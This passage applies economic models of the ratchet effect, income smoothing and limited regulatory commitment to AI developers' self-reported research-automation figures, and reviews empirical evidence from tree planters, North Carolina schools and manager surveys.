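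Acharya and Lambrecht model a situation much like this one, in which managers run a firm that outside shareholders partly own. The shareholders can see the firm's sales but not its costs, so they estimate its income from its sales and step in if they do not receive their share of that estimate. Because shareholders demand more when sales are higher, managers produce less than would be best for the firm. The shareholders know this and, when sales are a precise guide to costs, they infer the true income exactly. The managers still underproduce, because shareholders who expect underproduction would overestimate the firm's income if managers produced the best amount.

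With a precise guide of this kind, a firm whose outsiders have an effective claim on half of the income produces two thirds of its best output. If the best output were 90 units in a poor year and 120 in a good one, it would produce 60 and 80. The managers give up more in the good year, so output varies less than it should. Acharya and Lambrecht call this real smoothing, to distinguish it from smoothing that only moves money between years. Both this proportional cut and the constant cut in the reporting model come from a wish to keep expectations down, but only the proportional cut smooths the series.

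If the regulator of AI developers adds 6.3 points to every report, a developer whose true level is 30 but who reports 23.7 gets obligations based on 30. If it reports 30, it gets obligations based on 36.3. Each extra point it reports still costs it \$833,000 in the future, so it keeps understating and spends about \$2 million a year on misreporting, even though this deceives nobody.

Real regulators would not know $k$ or $v$, which would differ between companies. Suppose one developer has scrupulous staff and strict internal controls, so its $k$ is 0.3 and it understates by only 2.1 points. If the regulator adds 6.3 points to every company's figure, this developer would face obligations for 4.2 points of automation it does not have.

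Auditing can weaken or strengthen managers' incentive to underproduce. Acharya and Lambrecht find that managers underproduce less when outsiders observe sales with more error, because outsiders then respond less to each figure. Auditors who only make the sales figure more accurate could therefore increase underproduction. Auditors who examine the firm's underlying condition directly would reduce it.

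Similarly, an audit of an automation index could leave the regulator with worse figures than no audit at all if the auditor checked only that the developer had added up its ratings correctly. If the regulator then trusted the index more and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the understatement would grow from 3 points to 6.3. An auditor who sampled projects and interviewed the engineers about who had really made the decisions would also make misreporting harder. With $k$ at 0.3, the understatement would be 2.1 points even at the higher $\lambda$.

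### Rules that reward a smooth series

Smoothing means reporting a series that varies less than the true one. The linear rule gives a developer no reason to smooth, because each reported point is equally burdensome in unusual and typical years. Several rules that a legislature might find more natural do give developers a reason to smooth.

**Obligations that follow the highest report ever made.** A safety regulator might reasonably decide that a developer which has once reached 40% automation can do so again, and never relax its duties. Under this rule, the cost of a high report depends on what happens afterwards. If the developer never exceeds it, each point costs $c$ in every later year:

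$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{c}{(1+\rho)^j}=\frac{c}{\rho}$$

At a discount rate of 10%, this is $10c$, or \$10 million a point. If next year's report will be higher anyway, an extra point reported today matters for only one year and costs $c/(1+\rho)$, about $0.91c$.

A developer whose automation grows every year therefore feels little more pressure to underreport than under the ordinary ratchet, but one with an exceptional year feels much more. Suppose a developer's true figures are 30, then 40, then 30 in every later year, perhaps because one large project suited AI agents unusually well. If it reports 30 in the second year, its reports show no peak. It pays \$5 million for the misreporting and gives up \$2 million in prestige, but avoids obligations worth \$100 million.

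Developers would seldom be certain that a year was exceptional, but a modest suspicion would be enough to change their reports. If a developer sees a 10% chance that it will never beat this year's figure and a 90% chance that it will beat it next year, the expected cost of a point is about \$1.8 million, double what it would be if growth were certain.

Laws often sort companies into bands, so their obligations rise in steps. Suppose that a developer that reports 40 or more this year must meet additional duties costing \$10 million next year, and that its exact figure within a band doesn't affect its duties. The present value of that cost is about \$9.1 million. Away from the step, a higher figure brings no extra duties, so the developer adds two points for prestige. Near the step, it compares what it would lose by reporting less than 40 with the cost of the extra duties.

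A developer whose true figure is 50 would otherwise report 52. Reporting just under 40 costs it about \$7.2 million in misreporting and lost prestige, which is less than the duties would cost, so it stays below 40. A developer whose true figure is 55 would lose more than \$14 million by doing the same, so it accepts the duties. The break-even point is about 51.5. Every developer with a true figure between 38 and 51.5 therefore reports just below 40, and nobody reports anything from 40 up to about 53.

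A single developer's reports would barely change for years and then jump. If its true figures were 39, 43, 47, 51 and 55, it would report just under 40 for four years and then 57. The regulator would see no growth in the years when it could have prepared, and then a rise of 17 points at once. A cluster of reports below a step would not by itself reveal a ratchet, just as a cluster of firms that stop hiring at 49 workers does not.

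The cost of obligations may rise more than proportionally. The first few points might require paperwork and some extra security staff, while the last few might limit training, which could threaten the business. Suppose that next year's obligations equal this year's report and that $O$ points cost $O^2/60$ million dollars. Two years at 30 points would cost \$15 million each, or \$30 million in total. One year at 20 and one at 40 would cost \$6.7 million and \$26.7 million, or \$33.3 million in total, so reporting the same average evenly would save \$3.3 million.

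The developer's best report balances the rising cost of obligations against the cost of misreporting. With $v$, $k$ and $\rho$ as before, a developer reports 16.9 in a year when its true figure is 20, and 32.2 in a year when it is 40, understating by 3.1 and 7.8 points. The reported figures differ by about 15 points and the true ones by 20, so roughly a quarter of the variation is lost. These reports understate growth, whereas under a linear rule they exaggerated it as the end of the rule approached. An analyst would therefore need to know the rule behind a published series to know which way to correct its trend.

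### Holding automation back for a later year

Accountants studied smooth figures long before anyone measured AI research automation. The American conglomerate ITT reported higher earnings for 58 quarters in a row under Harold Geneen, who ran it from 1959 to 1977. Acharya and Lambrecht cite this as a case where people assumed the company had manipulated its numbers somewhat but did not think it had misled investors about its real growth.

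*A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1995) explains such behaviour by managers' wish to keep their jobs or avoid interference. The theory also assumes that people judging a manager's prospects give recent results more weight than older ones. Suppose a board gives this year's profit a weight of two thirds and last year's a weight of one third, and dismisses a manager whose score falls below 9.5. A manager earned 10 last year, has earned 12 this year and expects 8 next year. If he reports honestly, he will score 11.3 this year and 9.3 next year, and lose his job. If he moves 2 of this year's profit into next year, he will report and score 10 in both years, and keep his job. With equal weights, moving the profit would not help, because next year's score would be 10 either way.

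Managers in this position defer some profit in good years and report some future profit early in bad ones. *Smoothing income in anticipation of future earnings* reports evidence of both in company accounts, though selection bias might explain that evidence.

A developer could hold back reported automation in a similar way. It could rate borderline work strictly in a year when AI took over a great deal, then gradually relax the ratings. If its true figures over four years were 30, 40, 40 and 40, it could report 30, 33, 37 and 40. Each report would be at or below the truth, and the last would be accurate. The records would show three years of moderate progress instead of one sudden jump. Anthropic's index would allow this because so much of the work sits one level below "leads", but no source suggests that Anthropic has smoothed its figures this way.

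Unreported automation, unlike unreported profit, cannot be carried forward. A manager can add profit left out of this year's accounts to a later year's because it is a sum of money, but automation is a share of the work done in a given year. If a developer reports 33 when the truth is 40, and the true figure is still 40 the next year, it cannot add the missing seven points and truthfully report 47. Underreporting only lets its reports keep rising after the true figure has stopped. If automation fell, the gap would hide the fall only until the true figure dropped below the last report, after which the developer would have to overstate to keep its reports smooth.

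Fudenberg and Tirole's manager worries about a low report because poor results invite interference. The developer worries about showing investors a low figure, but also about showing the regulator a high one. A steady, moderate rise might suit both audiences. Managers smoothed their earnings even without a regulator raising their targets, so a smooth series of automation figures would not be enough to show a ratchet effect.

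### When a developer would overstate

In the formula, the understatement is negative when $v$ exceeds $F$. The investment benefit of reporting a point of automation then outweighs the burden of the later obligations it brings, so the developer reports more automation than it has. A later section takes up the empirical question of how $v$ and $F$ compare for actual AI companies.

The same conflict between rewards and standards arises inside firms. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, analyse a worker whose good results improve her standing in the job market but also lead her employer to expect more. Her incentive beyond this year's bonus is the career benefit minus the loss from facing higher expectations, and it can be positive or negative. Both parts are proportional to how much observers learn about her ability from the result, so a more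 precise measure enlarges this net incentive without changing its sign. If investors and regulators responded to automation reports in the same way, a more trusted index would lead those who already understate or exaggerate to do so more, unless it also made misreporting harder.

A rule based on growth can reverse the incentive even for a developer that gets no prestige from its figures. Suppose heavy duties begin when a reported figure doubles within a year. A regulator might prefer such a rule to one based on levels, since a sudden rise could be the best warning that AI is speeding up its own development. A developer whose true figures are 15 this year and 30 next year would trigger the duties by reporting honestly. If it reports 16 this year, it can report the true 30 next year, a rise of 87.5%, and avoid them. Misreporting by one point costs it \$50,000, while the duties might cost many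 millions.

Distorting the early figure costs less, because each point added to it allows the next figure to be two points higher while staying below a doubling. Suppose a developer expects its figure to rise from 15 this year to 36 next year and wants to report less than a doubling. It could report just under 30 next year, which would mean misreporting by six points at a cost of \$1.8 million, or it could overstate this year's figure by three points, at a cost of \$0.45 million. Leaving aside prestige and discounting, the cheapest plan is to report 17.4 this year and slightly less than 34.8 next year, for about \$0.36 million. Under that plan, two thirds of the misreporting is overstatement in the first year.

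To do this, the developer has to know a year ahead that a jump is coming. It may well know, since it tests new models internally before release and can see how its engineers work with them. The regulator would see a slightly high figure followed by fast but unremarkable growth.

Percentage growth is also a strange trigger for a figure that starts near zero, because a rise from 1% to 2% would count as a doubling. A developer whose figure climbed to 26%, as Anthropic's did, would need a first report above 13% to stay below a doubling. A rule that started duties after a rise of, say, 15 points in a year would not be triggered by a rise from 1% to 2%. It would also weaken the incentive to overstate the first report, because each point added there would allow only one more point in the second report, instead of two.

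A company's policy can contain a similar trigger, as Anthropic's does with its threshold of a doubled pace of progress. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, but did not find that it had. Such an error would have brought the company closer to its threshold, so Anthropic would have had no reason to introduce it on purpose.

If a regulator added a growth trigger to offset the ordinary ratchet's downward pull on early reports, the combination could easily misfire. Under a permanent linear rule, a developer that went from 15 to 25 would report 8.7 and then 18.7 if it ignored the trigger. Its true automation would have grown by two thirds, but its reported automation would have more than doubled, and the duties would begin. To avoid the duties, it would have to raise its first report, lower its second or do both, depending on how heavy the duties were.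 The regulator could not tell from the two figures which it had done.

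## Regulators that cannot bind themselves

Weitzman's planner raises targets by a fixed rule, and the AI regulator in the reporting model follows the same rule. A regulator free to set its own obligations for developers would probably still raise them after a high report, because the report shows where heavy obligations would do the most good.

Suppose heavy duties would cost a developer that is automating quickly \$8 million a year more than light duties, and would benefit the public by \$15 million a year more. Before anyone has reported, the regulator might promise light duties to everyone in return for honest figures. Once a developer has reported that it is automating quickly, moving it to heavy duties would bring a net gain of \$7 million a year. A public-spirited regulator would then break its promise, and a developer that foresaw this would not have trusted it.

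The regulator would do better if it could commit to a plan in advance. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never loses by being able to commit, since he can always commit to what he would have done anyway. They suggest that planners seldom manage it because a successor may not feel bound by the plan, a plan for many firms over many years is expensive to design, and it would have to specify a response to every piece of news that might arrive. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, likewise note that one administration cannot bind the next, and that new technologies can be impossible to describe in advance. That would be a serious difficulty for anyone trying to specify in 2026 what an AI developer should have to do in 2030.

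### Three degrees of commitment

Economists distinguish three cases, which differ in who can change next year's terms.

- **Full commitment.** In the first year the regulator announces what obligations will follow every possible series of reports. Nobody can change them later, even if the regulator and the developer both want to.
- **A renegotiable promise.** The regulator makes the same kind of announcement, and it stays in force unless both sides agree to replace it. Neither can change it alone.
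- **No commitment beyond the current year.** The regulator sets this year's obligations. Next year it can set whatever obligations it thinks best, using everything it has learned.

A government can usually amend its regulations without the regulated companies' consent, so an AI regulator with ordinary powers would be in the third position. To reach the second position, it would need something like a contract or licence that courts would enforce against it.

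### Paying for the truth

Suppose a regulator cannot commit beyond the current year, and a developer is automating quickly. The developer reports in the first year, and the regulator then sets duties for the second. Heavy duties would cost the developer \$10 million and light duties \$2 million. If the developer reports a low figure and the regulator believes it, the developer saves \$8 million in the second year, worth about \$7.3 million in the first at a discount rate of 10%. Leaving aside prestige and the cost of misreporting, the regulator has to offer at least that much to get a high report. The payment could be a grant, computing time or relief from some other duty.

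The regulator also has to pay in the first year. If it promised the money for the second year instead, it would already have the information by then and have no reason to pay, so the developer would not believe the promise.

The payment may attract a developer that is automating slowly. Suppose heavy duties would cost this developer \$12 million instead of \$2 million, because it would have to build security and oversight from almost nothing. If it claims to be automating quickly and stays, it collects \$7.3 million now and pays an extra \$10 million next year, worth \$9.1 million today, so the lie loses money. But it could collect the payment and then withdraw before the heavy duties apply, by closing the research programme they cover or moving it out of the regulator's reach. It would give up only next year's profit from that programme. If that profit would have been \$3 million under light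 duties, the loss is worth \$2.7 million today, and the developer comes out \$4.6 million ahead.

Let $P$ be the payment for a high report, $D$ the extra cost of heavy duties to the slow developer, $\pi$ the profit it would lose by withdrawing, and $\rho$ the discount rate. If the false claim costs nothing in itself, the deception pays when

$$P > \frac{\min(D,\pi)}{1+\rho}$$

The regulator needs a payment large enough to get the fast developer to report truthfully but small enough not to tempt the slow one. With these numbers, such a payment exists only if the slow developer would lose at least \$8 million by withdrawing. If it would lose \$20 million, any payment between \$7.3 million and \$9.1 million works. If it would lose \$3 million, no payment works, and the regulator would need another way to distinguish the two developers in the first year, such as a test that only a fast developer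 could pass cheaply.

### When the truth costs too much

Freixas and colleagues analyse a similar bargain between a planner and a firm over two years. The firm's productivity is either high or low and never changes, and only the firm knows which it is. Each year the planner offers a linear scheme (a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit produced), and he can revise both parts the next year. He sets the fixed sum so that a low-productivity firm makes no profit. If he knows that a firm has high productivity, he leaves it no profit either.

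A high-productivity firm therefore earns money in the second year only if the planner might mistake it for a low-productivity one. To make that possible, it has to produce exactly what a low-productivity firm would in the first year. Any output between that level and its own most profitable one would sacrifice some first-year profit and still reveal its high productivity.

A high-productivity firm weighs what it loses this year by hiding its productivity against what it gains next year. It hides if the loss is smaller than the gain it would get from a planner who knows that every such firm hides. It reveals itself if the loss is larger than the gain it would get from a planner who believes that every low output comes from a low-productivity firm. Between these limits it does each some of the time. The more often high-productivity firms reveal themselves, the more convincing a low output becomes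 and the more a firm gains by hiding, so in this range, if all of them revealed themselves, each would do better by hiding.

Freixas and colleagues work through a case in which producing $y$ units costs a firm $ky^2/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its productivity. Let $s$ be the bonus that the planner would offer if he knew the firm's productivity, and let $\delta = 1/(1+\rho)$ be the value today of one unit of money next year. A high-productivity firm is sure to reveal itself only if the first-year bonus is at least

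$$s\sqrt{\frac{\delta\,\theta_H}{\theta_H-\theta_L}}$$

where $\theta_H$ and $\theta_L$ are the two productivities. At a discount rate of 10%, a firm twice as productive as the other kind reveals itself when the bonus is about 1.35 times $s$. If it is only 10% more productive, the bonus has to be about 3.2 times $s$. In a relationship that lasted one year, the planner would set the bonus below $s$.

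The planner must pay more for truthful reports as the firms become more alike, because a firm loses almost nothing by imitating one very similar to it. When the productivity gap halves, next year's gain from hiding productivity roughly halves too, but this year's loss from hiding it falls to about a quarter. The planner also has less use for the information, since similar firms need similar treatment, and may reasonably decide not to pay for it.

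For a regulator of a few AI developers, this suggests that a company far ahead of the others might reveal its lead, while companies close together would probably give similar reports. But the firm in this model can hide only by producing less, so honest reports would be harder to obtain from an AI developer that could reclassify its work.

Freixas and colleagues also find that the planner sometimes does best by setting first-year terms that low-productivity firms cannot profitably accept. A productive firm can then hide its productivity only by shutting down for a year. An AI regulator that copied this would have to drive out the developers that automate least, which would be a poor way to make automation safer.

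### Why a precise report is too much to expect

An automation figure can take any value in a range, so a regulator would want to distinguish many kinds of developer. Laffont and Tirole study this harder problem in a model where a firm carries out one project a year for a regulator, for two years. Each project costs $\beta - e$. Only the firm knows its underlying cost $\beta$, which can be anywhere in a range and is the same in both years. The firm can reduce the cost by $e$ through effort that the regulator does not see. The regulator sees the final cost, reimburses it and adds a payment.

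A regulator that can commit to both years' terms in advance does best by offering the same terms in each, which means promising not to use what it learns in the first year. If it can commit only to the current year's terms, no first-year scheme can get every kind of firm to reveal its cost, however much the regulator pays.

To see why, suppose that a scheme did. In the second year the regulator would know each firm's underlying cost and pay it just enough to keep it working, so an honest firm would make no profit that year. Now consider two small lies:

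1. A firm imitates another whose cost is higher by a small amount $d$. In the second year the regulator overestimates its cost by $d$ and the firm keeps the difference, worth $\delta d$ today. To deter this lie, the scheme must make it reduce the firm's first-year profit by at least $\delta d$.
2. A firm imitates another whose cost is lower by $d$. In the second year it faces terms that it can meet only at a loss, so it quits. It loses nothing by quitting, because honesty would have earned it nothing that year either. To deter this lie, the scheme must make sure that it does not increase the firm's first-year profit.

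Let $g$ be the rate at which a firm's first-year profit changes as it imitates firms with slightly higher costs, and let $\delta > 0$ be the weight the firm places on second-year profit. Deterring the firm from overstating its costs requires $g \le -\delta$, and deterring it from understating them requires $g \ge 0$, so no scheme can deter both lies.

Different firms therefore choose the same result, which economists call pooling. Laffont and Tirole find that when the range of possible costs is small, the regulator can do little better than set one target for every firm. The only alternative that might do better is a complicated arrangement in which firms with very different costs still often produce the same result. Under the best common target, the most efficient firms put in little effort in the first year. In one of the cases Laffont and Tirole work out, the least efficient firms work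 harder than they would have to if the regulator knew their costs.

Firms may sort into a few groups, each with its own cost level. These levels must be a minimum distance apart, and that minimum grows as firms care more about the future. If AI developers behaved like these firms, a regulator that could not commit would learn only roughly which group each one was in, even if every report gave a percentage to one decimal place.

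The proof depends on firms losing nothing when they quit. Laffont and Tirole describe related work in which Baron and Besanko assume that the regulator must treat the firm fairly in the second year and that the firm must stay. They find that firms can then reveal their costs in the first year. A leading AI developer earns its money from customers and would lose a lot of it by leaving a large market, so it would be unlikely to exaggerate its automation, take a payment and quit. A small laboratory with few customers is closer to the firm in the proof. The large developer would still have a strong incentive to report too low a figure, but a regulator would be freer to pay it for a higher one.

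### Promises that both sides can rewrite

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares a series of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate. A seller deals repeatedly with a buyer, and only the buyer knows how much he values the good. Liang's lecture note of the same title sets out the model with two possible valuations, a fixed number of periods and no production costs. Like the fast-automating developer, the buyer with the higher valuation will face worse terms once the other side knows his type.

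Suppose a year's service is worth \$10 to one kind of buyer and \$6 to the other, it is available for three years, and both sides discount at 10%. Under one-year contracts, a high-value buyer who reveals himself in the first year will pay \$10 in each of the next two years. If he refuses the first offer and the seller concludes that he is a low-value buyer, he will pay \$6 in each of those years, a saving worth \$6.9 today. He will reveal himself only if the first year costs \$3.1 or less. But a low-value buyer would also accept that price, so accepting it would reveal nothing.

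A three-year contract changes this, because the seller cannot raise the price once the buyer has signed. A high-value buyer would refuse only in the hope of a better offer later. If he refuses, the seller will take him for a low-value buyer and offer the remaining two years at \$6 each, which would leave him \$6.9 better off in present value. Three years of service are worth \$27.4 to him, so he will sign for anything up to \$20.4. A low-value buyer, who values the three years at \$16.4, will refuse that price, so the seller learns which kind of buyer he has.

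With full commitment, the seller could announce that he would never make a second offer, and charge the high-value buyer \$27.4. He cannot do this with a renegotiable contract, because after a refusal both sides would gain from agreeing on a lower price. Hart and Tirole found that the best renegotiable contract closely resembles the sale of a durable good by a seller who cannot commit to keeping his price up. High-value buyers of such a good know that the price will fall after the first sales, so they hold out for the lower price.

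Renegotiation can do harm even though it happens only when both sides agree. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) explain the harm in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* with the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would prefer to cancel the test, but pupils who expect it to be cancelled will not study.

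An AI regulator could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it promises light duties to any developer that reports a low figure, but also limits how many AI agents that developer may run next year. The limit would cost a slow developer \$1 million and a fast one \$9 million. A fast developer that reported a low figure would save \$8 million in duties but lose \$9 million from the limit, so it would report truthfully without being paid to. But once a developer has reported a low figure and the regulator believes it, the limit serves no purpose. Both sides would then agree to drop it, and a fast developer that expected this would report a low figure.

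Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that renegotiation tends to slow the release of information, compared with full commitment. They also find that rigid terms can be valuable, and that the parties sometimes gain by choosing not to monitor something. *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* has a more hopeful result for parties that negotiate in many rounds before any terms take effect. As the risk that talks break down after each round approaches zero, the parties agree immediately on terms that separate the two types.

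A regulator of a few AI developers would do much better with a promise it could change only with the developer's consent than with no promise. A developer could then report a high figure and keep the terms that came with it. The regulator would still find it hard to threaten developers that report low figures, because by the time it had to carry out a threat, doing so would benefit nobody.

### When nobody knows yet, or the answer keeps changing

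All these models assume that a firm or buyer knows something the other side does not. But an AI developer may not know how much of next year's research AI could do. It would then resemble the worker in Bhaskar's model, who gains private information about how hard his job is only by slacking.

The figures below come from one version of an example by Bhaskar. The job is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the worker's chance of success depends on his effort.

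| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Worker makes an effort | 80% | 50% |
| Worker slacks | 50% | 20% |

Suppose the employer expects effort but the worker slacks. If the worker succeeds, the employer puts the chance that the job is easy at 62%, while the worker, who knows how little he tried, puts it at 71%. If he fails, the employer's estimate is 29% and the worker's is 38%. In both cases the employer thinks the job is less likely to be easy than the worker does, and so offers pay for next year that is generous by the worker's estimate.

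The employer could discourage slacking by rewarding first-year success more heavily. But if the worker can choose any level of effort, he can work harder than the employer intended, collect the larger reward and quit before the employer expects too much of him. Bhaskar proves that the employer then cannot get any intermediate level of effort in the first year, only none or the maximum. The problem eases if the job pays the worker more than he could get elsewhere, since he would lose the extra pay by quitting. A long-term contract can solve it.

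In AI regulation, the equivalent of slacking would be a half-hearted test of how much research a new model can do. Even if the developer reported the result truthfully, the regulator would underestimate the model. The regulator would therefore need to know how hard the developer had tried, as well as what it found. It would be most likely to get a thorough test from a developer that valued its business too much to leave it.

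Private information can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, Banchio and Yang (2021) study a seller and a buyer whose valuation can change between two periods, although a high valuation in the first makes a high one in the second more likely. The buyer has less to fear from revealing his first valuation, because the seller learns less from it about the second. They cite Kennan's finding that the seller does learn something under these conditions, unlike in Hart and Tirole's model, where the valuation is fixed.

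Under Banchio and Yang's assumptions, the seller does not profit from what she learns, earning no more than if she had posted both prices at the start. If she could commit, she would reward a purchase with a lower price next time, which would encourage the buyer to reveal his valuation. Without commitment, she raises the price after a purchase, because the purchase suggests that he will pay more. A seller who can commit benefits when the buyer's valuation changes over time. Banchio and Yang cite Battaglini's result that a patient seller with full commitment can earn almost as much as if she knew the buyer's valuation, as long as that valuation is not completely fixed.

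If developers' automation changes quickly, a regulator could expect somewhat more candid reports even if it cannot bind itself. It might still do as well by announcing several years of obligations in advance. The comparison between a regulator and the seller is imperfect, because the seller cares only about revenue, while a regulator might value an early warning even if it never changed anyone's obligations.

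### When other developers are watching

A regulator that broke a promise to one AI developer could lose the trust of the others. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) models this possibility with a principal, such as an employer, who deals with a very large number of agents. Each agent is either efficient or inefficient, and only that agent knows which. The principal can commit only to contracts for the current period. If she breaks a promise to any agent about later periods, all the agents see it, and those who have not yet revealed whether they are efficient never do.

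The principal keeps her promises only while she expects to gain more from future revelations than from exploiting the agents who have already come forward. If every efficient agent revealed himself at once, she would have nothing left to learn and would exploit them all, so agents would have to come forward gradually. Ekmekci and colleagues find that when everyone is patient enough, under the principal's best plan either no agent ever reveals himself, or some do in every period until all the efficient ones have.

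An agent who reveals that he is efficient gets good terms for several periods, after which the principal takes all the gains from his efficiency. She would like to pay the whole reward immediately, because later payments depend on her keeping her word. But a large enough first payment would tempt an inefficient agent to claim to be efficient, take the money and leave, as the slow developer did in the two-year example. So she spreads the reward over as few periods as she can without tempting inefficient agents to lie.

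The outcome depends on whether the information is worth more than it costs to obtain. In one example, inefficient agents have costs of 3 per unit. Efficient agents reveal their efficiency if their costs are 2 per unit, but not if they are 2.5. A larger difference makes the information more expensive, because efficient agents gain more by concealing their efficiency, but it increases the value of the information by even more. The analysis assumes that efficient agents are not too common at the start.

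The result does not carry over directly to a handful of developers. Suppose there are five, each with one lasting secret. Once the fifth reveals its secret, the regulator has nothing more to learn and no reason to keep its promises. The fifth developer foresees this and stays silent. That makes the fourth the last to come forward, so it stays silent for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Ekmekci and colleagues find that with a fixed, finite group of sufficiently patient agents, nobody reveals anything.

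Revelation becomes possible again if new agents keep replacing old ones, and Ekmekci and colleagues expect new technologies or changing markets to have a similar effect. Sizeable new AI developers rarely appear, but each new generation of models could change how much research existing developers automate. A regulator that expected to need honest reports on the next generation would have a reason to keep its promises about the current one, provided old reports went out of date quickly enough.

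Developers would also need to see whether the regulator had kept its word. If it raised one company's duties after a high report and cited confidential evidence of a different danger, other companies might not be able to tell whether it had broken a promise. A rival might be pleased to see the market leader burdened, but it would still learn what to expect if it reported a high figure itself.

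## Evidence from factories, schools, companies and experiments

Researchers have looked for the ratchet effect among tree planters, schoolteachers, company managers and laboratory volunteers, but there are no known studies of it among AI developers.

Most of the careful measurements of the ratchet effect come from places where people could lower their results only by doing less work, whereas an AI developer could do the same work and report a lower figure.

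### Planters who slowed down

Tree planters usually earn a fixed amount per tree. The manager sets the rate before planting starts and pays more for steep or rocky ground. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, report an experiment in which a manager let the rate change after planting began. In June 2010 he told his planters that he had not had time to inspect two blocks of land. He said they would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate they had earned on similar land shortly before. If they planted fewer trees in the first two or three days than they had on that earlier land, he would raise the rate for the whole block, including trees already planted. He had in fact chosen the new blocks because they were as easy to plant as the earlier land. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

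Eight planters expected to spend ten days on the larger block, and fifteen expected to spend about half as long on the smaller one. The table shows the average number of trees each planted per day.

| | Earlier land, fixed rate | New land, rate still open | New land, after the rate rose to 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger block | 1,821 | 1,246 | 1,650 |
| Smaller block | 1,667 | 1,566 | 1,910 |

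After adjusting for weather and for differences between planters, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output was 19% lower while the rate was open. They put the fall at 15% on the smaller block and 39.6% on the larger. The 39.6% figure is somewhat inflated because it divides a fall of 572 trees by the output their regression predicts at zero degrees with no rain. Compared with the 1,821 trees the planters had actually averaged, the fall is 31%. At the starting rate, holding back cost a planter on the larger block about \$92 a day.

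Planters on the larger block had more days ahead to earn a higher rate, so the result fits the prediction that people hold back more when their measured output affects more of their future. But the crews also differed in size. The manager looked at average output, so a planter who planted 150 fewer trees lowered the average by about 19 in the crew of eight and by 10 in the crew of fifteen. A small crew could also agree on a slow pace more easily. On the smaller block, nearly all of the fall came on the second day, after the planters had a chance to talk.

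The experiment was small, and on the larger block the days with an open rate were cooler and wetter than the days on the earlier land. On the smaller block, the unadjusted fall was only 6%, which could have been chance, so the estimate of 15% depends on the weather adjustment.

Output on the larger block stayed below its earlier level even though planters now earned a quarter more per tree. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have been reluctant to reveal that they had been holding back. An AI developer that had reported low figures for several years could be similarly reluctant to report higher ones, even if the regulator abolished the obligations, because a sudden jump in the index would invite questions about the earlier reports.

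Shearer later ran the experiment in reverse, starting planters well above the usual piece rate with the possibility that it would come down. *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (Amouzou Agbe and Shearer, 2022) reports that the planters held back while the cut was only a threat, but not after the manager had made it, which still left them above the usual rate. This suggests that they held back to influence the rate, not simply because they were annoyed at losing money.

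Amouzou Agbe and Shearer also ran their own experiment in 2019, with 37 planters in British Columbia. They offered planters a rate 4 cents lower, plus a fixed daily payment to compensate. Planters on the lower rate planted 6.5% fewer trees. An actual rate cut therefore reduced output by less than the chance of a rise had in 2010. The comparison is rough, because the land was different and the daily payment may also have made planters work less.

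### Schools that expected to keep their pupils

The planters' slowdown lasted a few days, but schools in North Carolina faced a ratchet for years. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of a school if its test scores beat a target that depended on how the same pupils had scored the year before. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, noticed that this gave some schools more reason to hold back than others. If fifth-graders did well, their sixth-grade target rose. A school that ran to eighth grade would have to meet that higher target itself, but a school that ended at fifth grade would not, because its pupils moved to another school.

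After the bonuses began, fifth-grade scores rose by 8.8 points at schools that ended at fifth grade and by 7.3 at schools that ran to eighth. Something else might have caused that gap, such as a change in which families lived near each kind of school, but most other changes would have affected fourth grade too. Macartney therefore compared it with the gap in fourth grade, where scores rose by 7.5 and 7.1 points. The gap was about one point wider in fifth grade, where the two kinds of school differed most in how much they had to lose from good results.

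He estimates the effect at 4.7 to 5.9% of a standard deviation in test scores. That is a small difference for one pupil, but he cites earlier research that attributes only 8 to 15% of a standard deviation to teachers. More than half of the effect seems to have come from teachers' effort, and most of the rest from principals moving teachers between grades.

The data cover 1994 to 2005 and include about 850 schools that ended at fifth grade, but only 97 that ran to eighth. Before the bonuses began, 94% of the schools that ran to eighth grade were in small towns or the countryside. A comparison that doesn't adjust for pupils and location shows no clear difference between the two kinds of school in any grade. Macartney also had to infer effort from scores, because nobody recorded how hard teachers worked. He found a similar effect when he compared schools ending at fifth grade with schools ending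 at sixth, but few of those ending at sixth kept the same grades throughout.

The evidence from schools and from planters both supports the reporting model's prediction that a developer understates less as the end of a rule approaches. Fifth-grade teachers whose pupils were about to leave were in the same position as a developer near the end of a rule.

Macartney's model also shows why a rising target does not always discourage effort: what pupils learn this year helps them next year. Suppose an extra point this year raises next year's target by 0.9 points and next year's score by 0.7. The school is then only 0.2 points worse off next year. If the target rose by only 0.7, the school would have no reason to hold back.

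### Managers whose targets became easier

The difference between a higher target and a harder one may explain why a large body of survey evidence points against a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* follows managers and executives through nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. After a good year, they tended to find their next target easier to meet. The paper therefore rejects the hypothesis that targets based on past performance undermine these managers' incentives. It also uses a model to show that the tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

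*The Ratchet Effect* finds this easing of targets stronger where successful managers have more private information about future performance, and where the company's long-term commitments are more credible. The result on commitments fits the theory well, since letting managers keep some of the benefit of good results encourages them to continue only if they believe the company will go on doing so. Companies may find such promises easier to keep than governments do, because a company that exploits its best managers is likely to lose them.

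Perceived difficulty is subjective, and a manager who has just had a good year may simply feel more confident. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that developers will hide their automation whenever a regulator uses past reports. If AI did much of a developer's security and audit work, more automation might also make heavier obligations cheaper to meet, so the developer would lose less from reporting high automation than the increase in its obligations suggests.

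### Learning to hide

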